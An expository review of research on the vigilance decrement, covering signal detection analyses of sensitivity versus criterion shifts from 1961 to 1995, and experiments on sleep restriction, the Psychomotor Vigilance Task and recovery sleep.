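All these explanations started from a fall in the number of signals people reported, and most experimenters of the period paid little attention to how often people reported a signal that was not there. Broadbent explained why at a symposium in 1961, according to *The vigilance decrement*. He had assumed that false reports were guesses. If a watcher sometimes presses the key at random, a few presses will coincide with real signals by luck, and the experimenter can correct for this by lowering the detection score slightly.

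But false reports may be more than random guesses. Suppose a man catches ten of twelve double jumps in the first half-hour and nine in the last. The same drop could have different causes. If he presses the key wrongly six times in each half-hour, he has probably become worse at telling a double jump from a single one. If his wrong presses fall from six to one, he may see the jumps as well as ever but have become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. If he looks away from the clock for part of the time, he will make fewer correct presses and fewer wrong ones.

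Colquhoun had noticed in some of his experiments that false reports rose and fell along with detections, which suggests that the watchers' readiness to press was changing. Researchers began to separate this from a real loss of sensitivity in the 1960s, which requires counting both detections and false reports. Even a careful experimenter in the 1950s might have struggled to do so because, as Teichner points out, people on a typical watch make very few false reports.

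Mackworth's remedies are open to the same doubt. A man who has just received a telephone call asking him to do better may watch more closely, or he may press the key at jumps he would otherwise have let pass. Benzedrine could also have either effect. Jenkins's results are more informative because he looked at false reports. On average, his watchers detected the most double steps and made the fewest false reports when they were responding quickly to the lights. If they had only become readier to press, both detections and false reports would have risen, so at least part of the variation was in how well they were following the pointer.

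## Whether watchers see less or report less, 1961 to 1995

At the 1961 symposium, Broadbent explained how false reports can show whether watchers are seeing less or have only become more reluctant to press the key. He used signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets had proposed in 1954.

*The vigilance decrement* describes an exchange there that shows how unfamiliar the idea was. Another participant had found that with practice people made fewer false reports and caught more signals, and he supposed Broadbent would call this a stricter standard. Broadbent disagreed, and explained at the blackboard that a stricter watcher makes fewer reports of every kind, and so misses more real signals. People who improve on both counts must have become better at telling signals from non-signals.

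### Evidence and a cutoff

The same event can make different impressions on a watcher, because the nervous system is noisy and attention fluctuates. One ordinary jump of the pointer looks a little longer than the next. Signal detection theory treats the strength of the impression as a single quantity, the evidence. The evidence from many non-signals forms a bell-shaped curve, and the evidence from many signals forms another further up the scale. The curves usually overlap, so some impressions could have come from either kind of event. The watcher sets a cutoff and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it.

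Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the watcher cannot tell signals from non-signals. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The watcher is reluctant to report signals when c is positive and reports them readily when c is negative.

These two numbers determine how often the watcher reports signals that are there (the hit rate) and signals that are not (the false-alarm rate):

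hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, so Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The online tutorial decidables' *Signal Detection Theory* explains that each rate is the share of the corresponding curve above the cutoff. The signal curve peaks d′/2 above the midpoint, and the cutoff is c above the midpoint, so the peak is d′/2 − c above the cutoff. Because the curve is symmetrical, the share above the cutoff is Φ(d′/2 − c). The non-signal curve peaks d′/2 below the midpoint, which gives the minus sign in the second formula.

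Suppose a watcher starts with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, and the hit rate later falls to 69%.

| | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, with a stricter cutoff | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

A watcher can miss the same number of signals by seeing less or by reporting less, and only the false alarms distinguish the two. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, complain that many vigilance experiments still rely on the hit rate alone.

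Researchers usually calculate d′ and c from the hit and false-alarm rates. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z is the inverse of Φ. A hit rate of 69% has a z of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 7% has a z of −1.5, so d′ is 2 and c is 0.5.

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ will change even when only the cutoff has moved. Researchers can test this assumption with confidence ratings but not with simple yes-or-no answers, so several of the important experiments used ratings.

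The numbers in the example are convenient rather than realistic. A person who pressed at 16% of the ordinary jumps on the clock test would make nearly 300 false reports in half an hour. Real watchers set a much stricter cutoff.

The two explanations call for different remedies in a factory. An inspector who has become reluctant to reject items may improve if told that faults are common or that missing one is costly. That would not help an inspector who can no longer see the faults, who may need better lighting or a rest. Stanislaw and Todorov say that inspectors' falling hit rates usually come from a change in the criterion, and that remedies based on this would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity.

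### The disagreement of 1963

In 1963, Broadbent and his colleague Margaret Gregory published the experiment behind his symposium talk. They asked people to rate their confidence, which gives more information than a yes or no. Counting only the confident reports shows how a person performs with a strict cutoff, and adding the hesitant ones shows how the same person performs with a looser one. Ratings can also help test the older view that false reports are blind guesses. If they were, hesitant reports should be right no more often than chance. Broadbent said his data did not fit this view.

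Broadbent and Gregory found that people became stricter about reporting signals as the watch went on, with both sounds and lights. However, the hit rate did not fall in this study, so it could show that people's criteria change over a watch but not that such a change causes the usual decline in hits.

Their 1965 experiments were closer to a normal watch. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and between one and about three and a half flashes a minute were slightly brighter. After every flash, people answered yes or no and said whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory found no sign of a fall in d′ when the room was quiet.

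Jane Mackworth and Taylor, also in 1963, came to the opposite conclusion. In their task a clock hand moved smoothly instead of jumping, and the signal was a pause of a fraction of a second. They found that d′ fell during the watch, even when people knew how the signals were distributed. It also fell in a forced-choice version, where people knew that one of several alternatives contained a signal and had to pick it. Reluctance to report cannot explain a decline in such a test, so the decline is good evidence that people were seeing less.

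The hand's smooth movement made the false-alarm rate hard to measure. The rate is the number of false reports divided by the number of non-signals, but smooth movement provides no separate non-signals to count. Mackworth and Taylor marked the clock face into five-second intervals and allowed one report at the end of each. But the pauses that watchers had to detect lasted only about 0.2 seconds. If people made a new judgment every 0.2 seconds, they had 25 times as many chances for a false alarm as the researchers had assumed, and the true d′ was higher than calculated.

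Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965) tested whether the assumed time between judgments affected the result. Housewives in separate booths watched the clock on television monitors for an hour and responded as soon as they saw one of its 180 pauses. Mackworth calculated d′ first as if they had made a judgment in every interval the length of a pause, then as if they had made one every five seconds. In one group d′ fell by 0.4 over the hour on either assumption. In the other it fell by 0.65 with the shorter interval and 0.86 with the longer one. The choice of interval changed the level of d′ a good deal but made little difference to its decline.

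She also gave figures for people from her other experiments who had used the five-second intervals. In one such group the hit rate fell from 70% in the first ten minutes to 44% in the last, while the false-alarm rate was 1.4% in both periods. She calculated that d′ fell by 0.68.

Calculated from the same figures, c rises from about 0.8 to 1.2, but the false-alarm rate was the same at the end as at the start. Because that rate depends only on how far the cutoff is from the non-signal curve, the simplest interpretation is that these people had not also become stricter. The cutoff stayed where it was, and the signals became harder to distinguish from ordinary movement, which shifted the midpoint between the curves and raised c. A rise in c therefore does not always mean that a watcher has become more cautious, so it helps to check the false alarms too.

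The main reason to doubt these results is the small number of false alarms. With about nine empty intervals a minute, a rate of 1.4% is little more than one false report per person in ten minutes. One or two extra presses would have changed the estimate noticeably.

### What differed between the tasks

Broadbent and Gregory thought that sensitivity might fall only in tasks that needed difficult sensory adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* rejects this explanation of the disagreement because Mackworth and Taylor had found a decline in both easy (d′ of 3) and hard (d′ of 1) versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

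Other differences look more important. Subjects in Broadbent and Gregory's 1965 experiments knew when the next flash would come and could relax for a few seconds between flashes. Mackworth and Taylor's subjects could never safely look away, because the moving hand they watched could pause at any moment. They also had a chance to respond every five seconds, whereas subjects in Broadbent and Gregory's first study responded about once a minute or less.

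Jane Mackworth later tested the effect of the task's pace. When the signals were brighter flashes, d′ fell if the ordinary flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. In 1968 she compared the smoothly moving clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping one, and d′ fell only with the smooth one. On this evidence, the fall in detections that Norman Mackworth found in the 1940s may have had little to do with seeing less.

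In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson reviewed the published studies. Under the heading "Is There a Sensitivity Decrement? No" they listed more than ten studies besides those of Broadbent and Gregory. Under "Yes" they listed Mackworth and Taylor's original paper and five more studies, but all of these used the smooth clock and came from Mackworth or Taylor. A third group of studies had found a decline under some conditions and not others. Swets and Kristofferson advised experimenters to use weaker signals and aim for false-alarm rates above 2%, so that they could measure d′ more reliably.

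Swets returned to the question in 1977, when there were about 30 new studies, roughly half of them industrial. He concluded that a fall in sensitivity was "not very likely" with typical displays. When sensitivity (d′) did fall by a statistically reliable amount, the loss was about 20%. People consistently became stricter over time about reporting a signal. This explained the whole fall in detections in many studies and at least part of it in nearly all.

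### Craig's explanation of the stricter criterion

Signal detection theory describes a change in the criterion but does not explain it. In 1978 the British psychologist Angus Craig proposed that people begin a watch expecting too many signals and then correct themselves.

One argument starts from probability matching, the finding that observers with enough training and information tend to report signals about as often as signals occur. At the start of a watch they report too many. If they then report fewer until the two numbers match, they will make fewer false alarms but also fewer hits.

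Suppose a watcher sees 1,000 events, of which 20 are signals, and has a d′ of 3 throughout.

| | c | Hits | False reports | Reports for each signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 17 | 22 | about 2 |
| After adjusting | 1.0 | 14 | 6 | 1 |

The watcher sees as well as before and makes 12 mistakes instead of 25, although the drop in hit rate from 84% to 69% looks like a typical vigilance decrement.

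Even the later cutoff is looser than it should be if all mistakes matter equally. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best cutoff. It uses an older measure of the criterion, β, which is the height of the signal curve at the cutoff divided by the height of the non-signal curve there:

best β = (probability of a non-signal ÷ probability of a signal) × (value of a correct "no" + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

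With 980 non-signals to 20 signals, the best β is 49 if both kinds of correct response are equally valuable and both kinds of error equally bad. For a d′ of 3 this means a c of about 1.3, at which the watcher would catch only 12 of the 20 signals and make two or three false reports. A radar operator should be much readier to report, because missing a submarine is far worse than sending someone to look at an empty patch of sea. Few laboratory watchers have such a reason, so they may be sensible to report less.

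Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that people first report too many signals and then adjust. Baddeley and Colquhoun had shown in 1969 that people's willingness to report depends strongly on how common signals are. They showed a row of six discs every two seconds, and the signal was a slightly larger disc, which appeared in between 2% and 36% of the rows. Hit and false-alarm rates were both higher when signals were more common. Over the session people became a little stricter about reporting, more so when signals were rare, while d′ did not change overall.

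Training may create the false expectation. Trainees usually see many signals in a short time so that they quickly learn to recognise them. Gawron reports that newly trained operators decline more than experienced ones. The decline was smaller when the training included few signals.

Craig's account implies that reports stop falling once they are as frequent as signals. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" in which they might keep falling. A watcher who gets no feedback can estimate how common signals are only from his own reports. If he misses some, he concludes that signals are rarer than they are, sets a stricter cutoff for reporting one, and so misses more. This would explain why feedback worked so well in Norman Mackworth's experiments, since each announcement of a miss would correct the estimate.

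Recovery is harder to explain this way. Someone who has learned in half an hour that signals are rare should still know it half an hour later, yet the men who alternated with a partner at Mackworth's clock came back at full efficiency. Broadbent suspected that a change in the criterion also caused recovery after a rest. If so, something other than knowledge of the signal rate must have changed the criterion, perhaps the watcher's alertness or willingness to make an effort.

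A watcher who reports fewer signals only because he has learned that they are rare is not fatigued. If he reports fewer because he is tired of the task, he can fairly be called fatigued, since fatigue can lower willingness as well as ability. A higher c alone does not distinguish these cases, but a rest might, since it should restore willingness without changing what he has learned.

Craig's account does not explain a fall in d′. Mackworth and Taylor's subjects still lost sensitivity when they knew the distribution of the signals, so mistaken expectations were not the only cause of their decline.

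### Parasuraman's experiments

Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies tried to identify the tasks in which sensitivity falls. They sorted the published experiments by whether people watched or listened, how many sources they had to monitor, how fast the events came, and what kind of comparison they had to make to detect a signal.

In a simultaneous task, everything the watcher needs is present in the event itself, as when one of a pair of lights is sometimes dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the watcher has to compare the event with a memory of a normal one, as when a single light is sometimes dimmer than usual.

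Parasuraman and Davies found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the task was successive, and even then not always. Whether people watched or listened made no clear difference, and neither did the number of sources.

Classifying other people's experiments after the fact is a weak test, since they differ in many ways besides the ones being compared. So in 1979 Parasuraman published an experiment that varied the two important features directly. People heard short sounds either 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a burst with a 1,000-hertz tone in it. In the successive task, each sound was a 1,000-hertz tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one.

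He presented about one signal a minute at the slow pace and two at the fast pace, so one sound in 15 was a signal at either pace. Any effect of speed therefore could not come from signals making up a smaller share of the sounds. After every sound, people gave one of four confidence ratings, so he could estimate sensitivity without relying on a single cutoff. After practising, they did three 15-minute blocks.

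| | 15 sounds a minute | 30 sounds a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Tone within noise (simultaneous) | Sensitivity steady | Sensitivity steady |
| Louder tone (successive) | Sensitivity steady | Sensitivity fell |

Hits and false alarms both became less frequent in all four groups. Everyone seems to have become stricter about reporting a signal, and only those who had to compare rapidly presented sounds with a memory also became worse at telling them apart. This makes the 1963 results easier to reconcile. Broadbent and Gregory's brighter flash was a successive task, but a fairly slow one, with one flash every 3.5 seconds. Mackworth and Taylor's clock never paused between events, and people had to compare the hand with how it had just been moving to notice that it had stopped.

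The jumping clock does not fit the classification easily. Its hand moved 60 times a minute, and detecting a double jump would seem to require comparing it with the remembered size of an ordinary one, yet Jane Mackworth found no loss of sensitivity on it in 1968. The classification is therefore only a guide to where sensitivity may fall.

Parasuraman's two listening tasks differed in more than memory, because only the simultaneous one involved finding a signal in noise. He addressed this in an experiment with a pair of flashing lights. In the successive task, the signal was a slight dimming of both lights. In one simultaneous task, only one light dimmed, and in another a small circle appeared in the centre of one light. Hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the successive task.

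It is less certain why comparing a signal with memory should become harder as the watch goes on. Davies and Parasuraman thought that holding a standard in mind draws more heavily on the watcher's limited mental resources. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites supporting experiments in which faster events, irregular timing and uncertainty about where a signal would appear all impaired performance more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. But this explanation, like other resource theories, is open to the objection that nobody has specified the resource.

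*The vigilance decrement* suggests habituation instead. The brain responds less and less to a recurring event, and the effect may carry over to signals that resemble that event. A slightly louder tone sounds much like the ordinary tone, whereas a tone in noise does not sound much like noise alone, so habituation could explain the listening results without reference to memory. It fits the experiment with lights less well, because a pair with one slightly dimmer light resembles the usual display about as closely as a pair with two, yet d′ did not fall when only one light was dimmer.

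### The 1995 meta-analysis

By the early 1990s the usual view was that a watcher's sensitivity falls only in unusually demanding tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, published in 1993, attributes most of the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal and limits losses of sensitivity to tasks with faint signals, fast events or a heavy load on memory.

Judi See and colleagues challenged this in 1995. They collected 42 studies, published between 1980 and 1992, that reported a measure of sensitivity for adults and covered 138 conditions. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, then divided the result by a measure of the random variation in the scores (the square root of the error term for the effect of time). A positive result meant that sensitivity had fallen.

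The great majority of conditions gave a positive result. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, because a few very large effects, including one near 5, pulled the average up. See and colleagues concluded that losses of sensitivity were much more common than researchers had believed, and occurred in many kinds of task besides fast successive ones. Swets had said in 1977 that a loss of sensitivity was unlikely in a typical experiment.

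The reversal probably comes partly from the method. Swets mostly looked at whether each study had found a statistically reliable fall. Vigilance experiments are often small and can easily miss a moderate effect. If ten such studies each find a modest but nonsignificant decline, a reviewer who counts significant results will conclude that there was no decline, while one who averages the effects will find a clear one.

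The reviews also drew on different studies, Swets on work from the 1960s and 1970s and See and colleagues only on work from 1980 onwards. By then researchers knew which tasks were likely to reduce sensitivity, and those who wanted to study the effect may have chosen such tasks. In that case the average would overstate how often sensitivity falls in an ordinary watch, even if every study was sound.

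An effect size of 0.73 is also hard to translate into missed signals. It measures the decline against random variation in the scores. When the same people are tested in every period, that variation usually leaves out the lasting differences between them, so the decline looks larger than it would against the full spread of ability in a group. A factory manager would learn more from the loss in d′ itself, and could use it to work out how many faults the inspectors would miss.

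The detailed results partly confirmed Parasuraman's findings. See and colleagues added a distinction between sensory tasks, where the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, and cognitive tasks, where it depends on what a symbol means, as when watching for a zero in a series of blurred digits. In successive sensory tasks, the kind Parasuraman had tested, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

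Simultaneous tasks with symbols followed a similar pattern, with the predicted loss reaching about 0.5, which was unexpected under Parasuraman's classification. In the other two kinds of task (simultaneous sensory and successive cognitive), the predicted loss was slightly smaller when events came faster. These finer patterns are less secure than the overall average because so many factors interact.

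More demanding tasks also had lower sensitivity overall and larger declines, which gave some support to Broadbent and Gregory's old suggestion. The suggestion may be right about watches in general even if it is a poor explanation of why their results differed from Mackworth and Taylor's.

The meta-analysis was about sensitivity, so its results are not evidence against a stricter criterion in the same experiments. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, still describe shifts in criterion as common and losses of sensitivity as more selective. They also count lapses of attention as a separate cause. Jerison and Pickett pointed out in 1963 that a person who is not attending to the display will miss signals even if neither sensitivity nor criterion has changed. Since 2016, researchers have argued that such lapses,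 together with very low false-alarm rates, can make d′ appear to fall when it has not.

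## Sleep loss and recovery sleep, 1985 to 2026

Long watches are a poor way to count lapses of attention because they contain few signals. Sleep researchers instead use a test that requires a response every few seconds, so nearly every lapse shows up as a slow reaction.

### The Psychomotor Vigilance Task

Dinges and Powell (1985), in *Microcomputer analyses of performance on a portable, simple visual RT task*, described the test that became the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, or PVT. They wanted a short, portable test that was free of practice effects and sensitive to lost sleep. Experimenters then usually measured the effects of sleep loss with long tasks, which Heslegrave and Angus (1985), in *The effects of task duration and work-session location on performance degradation*, considered impractical outside the laboratory.

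The equipment was a British reaction timer built into a cassette recorder. The person watches a small window. After an unpredictable wait of 1 to 10 seconds, a millisecond counter appears and starts running, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. The counter shows the reaction time for 1.5 seconds before the next wait begins. The test lasts ten minutes. Later versions use waits of 2 to 10 seconds and yield roughly 100 responses per session.

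Pressing a button when a number appears takes little learning, so practice is less likely to hide fatigue. Dorrian, Rogers and Dinges explain in *Psychomotor Vigilance Performance* that scores on many other tests vary too much, between people and within the same person, to track someone through several days of lost sleep.

Dinges and Powell's software discarded reaction times of 100 milliseconds or less, since nobody can respond that fast. It then calculated the average, the fastest and slowest 10% of responses, and the average for each minute. The fastest responses show the person's best remaining performance, the slowest reflect lapses, and the minute-by-minute averages show the time-on-task effect within the session. Researchers now usually also count lapses, defined as responses over 500 milliseconds.

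The software could also turn each reaction time into a speed by dividing one by it. Suppose that 99 responses take 250 milliseconds each and one takes ten seconds because the person nodded off. The average reaction time rises from 250 to 348 milliseconds, as if every response had taken 39% longer. The average speed falls by only 1%, from 4 to 3.96 responses a second. Average speed therefore stays close to that of a typical response, and the ten-second response is counted separately as a lapse.

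Dinges and Powell tested the system on people who stayed awake and worked almost continuously for 54 hours. The test is realistic for the military, but it doesn't separate the effects of sleep loss from those of heavy work, since everyone experienced both at once.

### How time awake and time on task combine

Even rested people lapse more as a session goes on, as in the simple reaction task that Borghetti and colleagues describe. Sleep loss makes people perform worse from the start and decline faster. In a 1972 study by Lisper and Kjellberg, people responded to sounds for ten minutes, and their reactions slowed more over that time after a night without sleep than after a normal night.

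In an invented example, a rested person has one lapse in the first five minutes of a ten-minute test and two in the last five. After a night awake, the same person has four lapses and then ten. If sleep loss only added three lapses to each half, the second half would have five. The other five occur because sleep loss also makes the person tire faster during the test. Someone who has been up all night can therefore look nearly normal for the first minute or two.

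Julian Lim and David Dinges published a meta-analysis in 2010 of 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Sleep loss had its largest effect on lapses in simple attention tasks, at 0.78 standard deviations, and its smallest on accuracy in reasoning tests, at 0.13, which was not statistically reliable. These figures compare sleepless people with rested ones and do not measure how quickly either group declines within a session. They suggest that sleep loss most impairs performance on dull tasks requiring steady attention, which are also the tasks on which people decline with time.

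Sleepiness depends on the time of day as well as on hours awake. In the usual model, described in *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003), a drive for sleep builds up during waking and falls during sleep, and a daily rhythm moves the threshold at which a person falls asleep. Someone who stays up all night will therefore usually perform worse at five in the morning than at noon, seven hours later. An experimenter who tested only at those two times would see an apparent recovery that was not due to sleep or rest.

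### The dose-response experiments of 2003

Most sleep-deprived people lose a little sleep on many nights in a row rather than missing a whole night. In 2003, two laboratories published experiments that reproduced this pattern with different amounts of sleep.

Van Dongen and colleagues had healthy adults live in the laboratory for 20 days. After three nights with eight hours in bed, each person was allowed four, six or eight hours a night for 14 nights, always getting up at half past seven. They took a ten-minute PVT every two hours while awake. For comparison, 13 other people stayed awake for 88 hours.

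*Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, by Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues, reports a study of people with commercial driving licences who spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. They then spent eight hours in bed for each of three nights, which allowed the researchers to measure how much their performance recovered.

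| | 14-night experiment | 7-night experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35 adults aged 21 to 38 | 66 drivers aged 24 to 62 |
| Hours in bed | 4, 6 or 8 | 3, 5, 7 or 9 |
| Average hours asleep | 3.9, 5.5 or 6.7 | 2.9, 4.7, 6.3 or 7.9 |
| Lapses | Kept growing at 4 and 6 hours | Kept growing at 3 hours, rose late in the week at 5, no reliable rise at 7 or 9 |
| Sleepiness ratings | Rose early, then changed little | Rose only at 3 hours |

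In the 14-night experiment, people who slept six hours a night lapsed about as often after two weeks as people who had missed one night of sleep. People often quote the experiment as showing that six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep, but the scheduling company Soon explains in *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026) that this comparison applies to the four-hour group.

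The researchers calculated that lapses grew in almost direct proportion to the time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for 18 hours, about 2.2 hours over that limit, and over 14 days the excess comes to about 30 hours. With four hours in bed, it comes to about 58. Someone who skips one night's sleep has an excess of 24 hours by the next bedtime, and someone who skips two has an excess of 48. The 15.8-hour limit is an average, and individuals differ from it by several hours, so it is a poor guide to how much sleep any one person needs.

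Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses kept accumulating for two weeks, whereas Belenky and colleagues concluded that people who spent five or seven hours in bed got worse for a few days and then settled at a lower level of performance. A week of restricted sleep may be too short to distinguish a plateau from a slow decline, particularly with only 13 or 14 people in each of those groups. Belenky and colleagues' evidence on the seven-hour group is also weaker than their summary suggests. These people were never reliably slower than the nine-hour group during the week, and they fell reliably below their own baseline only on the second and third days of recovery.

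Both laboratories could rule out practice and boredom with the test as the main explanation, because the groups with the most sleep took the same test day after day and hardly changed. In Belenky and colleagues' experiment, however, the short sleepers did more work, since the three-hour and five-hour groups took extra tests at midnight and at two in the morning to fill the time. People who sleep less also have more waking hours in which to get tired from other things, so any experiment that shortens sleep will have this problem unless people spend the extra hours doing nothing.

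Belenky and colleagues found that short sleep slowed people's fastest responses as well as making lapses more frequent. They looked at the fastest 10% of responses, which occasional lapses would hardly affect, and found that these slowed in the three-hour and five-hour groups. This contradicted an older theory that sleep loss causes only lapses and that people perform normally between them.

The British sleep researcher Jim Horne proposed that the first part of the night, which has most of the deep slow-wave sleep, does the essential repair, and that the rest is optional. Belenky and colleagues' sleep recordings showed that even the three-hour group kept its usual amount of slow-wave sleep. It lost sleep in the other stages, and its performance still got worse every day. The lighter stages and dreaming sleep therefore seem to contribute something that deep sleep alone does not, unless what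 matters is simply the length of the waking day.

### Feeling less tired than the scores suggest

In both experiments, sleepiness ratings rose less than performance declined. The 14-night experiment used a seven-point scale. According to Soon, three days without sleep raised the ratings by more than two points, while two weeks of four-hour or six-hour nights raised them by about one. The four-hour and six-hour groups gave similar ratings, although their lapse counts clearly differed.

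In the 7-night experiment, the five-hour group had more lapses by the end of the week but reported no reliable increase in sleepiness. The three-hour group felt much sleepier, and during the recovery nights its sleepiness ratings returned to normal but its reaction speed did not.

One likely reason people underrate their impairment is that they compare their state with how they felt recently. After ten days of short nights, they may have forgotten what full alertness is like and call their new state normal. The rating scale is also coarse, and with only 13 people, ratings have to change quite a lot before the difference is reliable. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ratings miss part of the impairment, but weaker evidence that people feel no impairment. Either way, a worker who feels fine after a week of poor sleep may still have lapses in attention.

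Brain recordings did not track the impairment either. In Van Dongen and colleagues' experiment, slow theta rhythms in the waking brain, a common marker of sleepiness, did not increase with the amount of sleep people had lost. The most direct evidence of accumulated sleep loss came from a button-press test that measured reaction times in milliseconds.

### How fast sleep restores performance

In Belenky and colleagues' experiment, the three-hour group recovered a good deal after the first eight-hour night but then stopped improving. After three nights its members were still slower and lapsed more than at the start. The five-hour group showed no reliable improvement over the three nights.

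According to Belenky and colleagues, people usually recover quickly from one continuous period without sleep. Their study did not include people who had lost sleep this way, so the comparison with repeated short nights depends on other experiments. If the comparison is right, people take longer to recover from many short nights even when the initial harm is no greater.

The simplest explanation is that people had no chance to catch up on sleep. The three-hour group had lost more than 20 hours over the week. With eight hours in bed on the recovery nights, they slept no longer than they had before the experiment, so they made up none of the loss. They improved only because they were no longer losing sleep.

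Sleep can also make up for lost time by becoming deeper, mainly after a long spell awake. Soon reports that after 88 hours without sleep, slow brain waves in the first four hours of recovery sleep reached 172% of their usual strength, but they did not progressively strengthen over 14 short nights. If deep slow waves help the brain repair the effects of being awake, someone who has been short of sleep for weeks gets less benefit from an ordinary night's sleep than someone who has just missed a single night.

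Belenky and colleagues preferred a third explanation. They suggested that the brain adapts to repeated short nights by lowering its working capacity to a level it can sustain, perhaps through changes in which genes are active, and needs several days to raise it again. This would explain both the plateau they saw and the slow recovery. But they took no brain measurements that could confirm it, and Van Dongen and colleagues did not find a plateau.

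Another experiment that Van Dongen and colleagues describe, by Drake and others, supports some kind of adaptation. People lost about eight hours of sleep in one night, over two nights with four hours in bed, or over four nights with six. Those who lost it most slowly did best. Van Dongen and colleagues reply that this assumes everybody needs exactly eight hours in bed and that time in bed equals sleep. If some people needed only seven hours, those in the slowest group lost less sleep than the experimenters thought.

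Later experiments varied the time people could spend in bed to recover. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (2010), 159 adults spent four hours in bed on each of five nights, then 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 hours on a single recovery night. People recovered more when they slept longer, but lapses had not fully returned to baseline even after ten hours in bed. The eight-hour limit on time in bed is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Belenky and colleagues' volunteers failed to recover.

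Banks, Jones and colleagues (2023) extended the design with five more nights of four hours' sleep after the recovery night, a pattern that resembles two working weeks separated by one long lie-in. They conclude that full recovery takes many consecutive days of enough sleep. Over the first few days, the experiments fairly consistently show that a long night recovers much of the loss but not all of it. How long full recovery takes is less certain, because few experiments have kept people in the laboratory long enough to see performance return completely.

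Field evidence is consistent with these findings but harder to interpret. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026) gave 17 controllers a three-minute reaction test before their shifts, during a break and afterwards, and collected 471 usable results. Controllers were slower and lapsed more after a shift than before it, but they rarely missed a stimulus altogether. Even before a shift, they responded more slowly than a group of students and other young adults who had been awake for 20 hours in a laboratory.

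Drogoul and colleagues take this as a sign that the controllers had not recovered between shifts. They may be right, since shift workers often sleep badly. But the controllers averaged 42 years old and the laboratory group 23, and reactions slow with age. The controllers also used ordinary workstations. A better comparison would be the same controllers after two weeks of holiday. The decline over a shift could reflect either the work or the time awake, because a controller at the end of eight hours' work has also been awake eight hours longer.

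### Rest without sleep

Waking rest restores performance after mental work, as it did for the men who took turns at Mackworth's clock and for O'Brien and colleagues' volunteers after their Stroop task.

Sleepiness differs from fatigue caused by work, and the timing of lapses among Belenky and colleagues' volunteers is good evidence of this. The three-hour group did worse at nine in the morning, after two hours awake and almost no work, than at nine at night, after a day of tests. The gap widened over the week. If work had caused most of their lapses, they would have done worse in the evening. The daily rhythm, which tends to make people more alert in the early evening, explains the pattern better, perhaps together with the grogginess that follows waking.

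In a study by Rivas-Vidal and colleagues, demanding work temporarily hid sleepiness, which returned when people sat quietly. Volunteers began and ended each session by looking at a cross on a screen for three minutes and then closing their eyes for three. After only two hours of sleep, they rated their drowsiness, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.48 during the first quiet period, 0.32 while working in a simulated cockpit, and 0.50 during the last quiet period.

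Looking at a cross for six minutes is a monotonous way to rest, and closing one's eyes would make anyone feel drowsier. The same people might have felt more awake after a walk, but they would have needed just as much sleep and would probably have felt sleepy again once they sat down. Fatigue after a Stroop task, by contrast, fades when people do nothing in particular.

The same study shows why experimenters should not test people as soon as they wake up. The volunteers did their second session straight after two hours in bed, so some of their drowsiness may have been grogginess that would have passed within the hour. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues suggest that this grogginess may have cancelled out the small benefit of the sleep, which would help explain why short sleep had so little effect on test scores.

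### Sleep-like activity in a waking brain

The two states are less clearly distinct in the brain. The idea that microlapses, or brief gaps in processing, cause fatigue is adapted from theories of sleep loss, in which the brain wavers between waking and sleeping. A computational model based on this idea fits data from both a long session and 24 hours without sleep. The two states may therefore share a mechanism, though a flexible model can often fit two sets of data that have different causes.

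Experiments on animals gave the idea a physical basis. In 2011 Vladyslav Vyazovskiy, Giulio Tononi and colleagues kept rats awake for longer than usual and recorded from nerve cells in their cortex. Small groups of cells briefly went silent, as they do in deep sleep, while the rats were moving about with their eyes open. Cells in one area could be silent while those in another were active, which is why researchers call this local sleep. The silences became more frequent the longer the rats stayed awake, and the rats got worse at reaching for sugar pellets.

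Yuval Nir and colleagues found something similar in people in 2017. Epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons did a version of the PVT with pictures, some after a night without sleep. Just before a slow response, individual cells reacted to the picture more weakly and later than usual, and the surrounding tissue showed more of the slow rhythms typical of drowsiness. This timing supports a link between the local changes and lapses, though patients with epilepsy are an unusual group.

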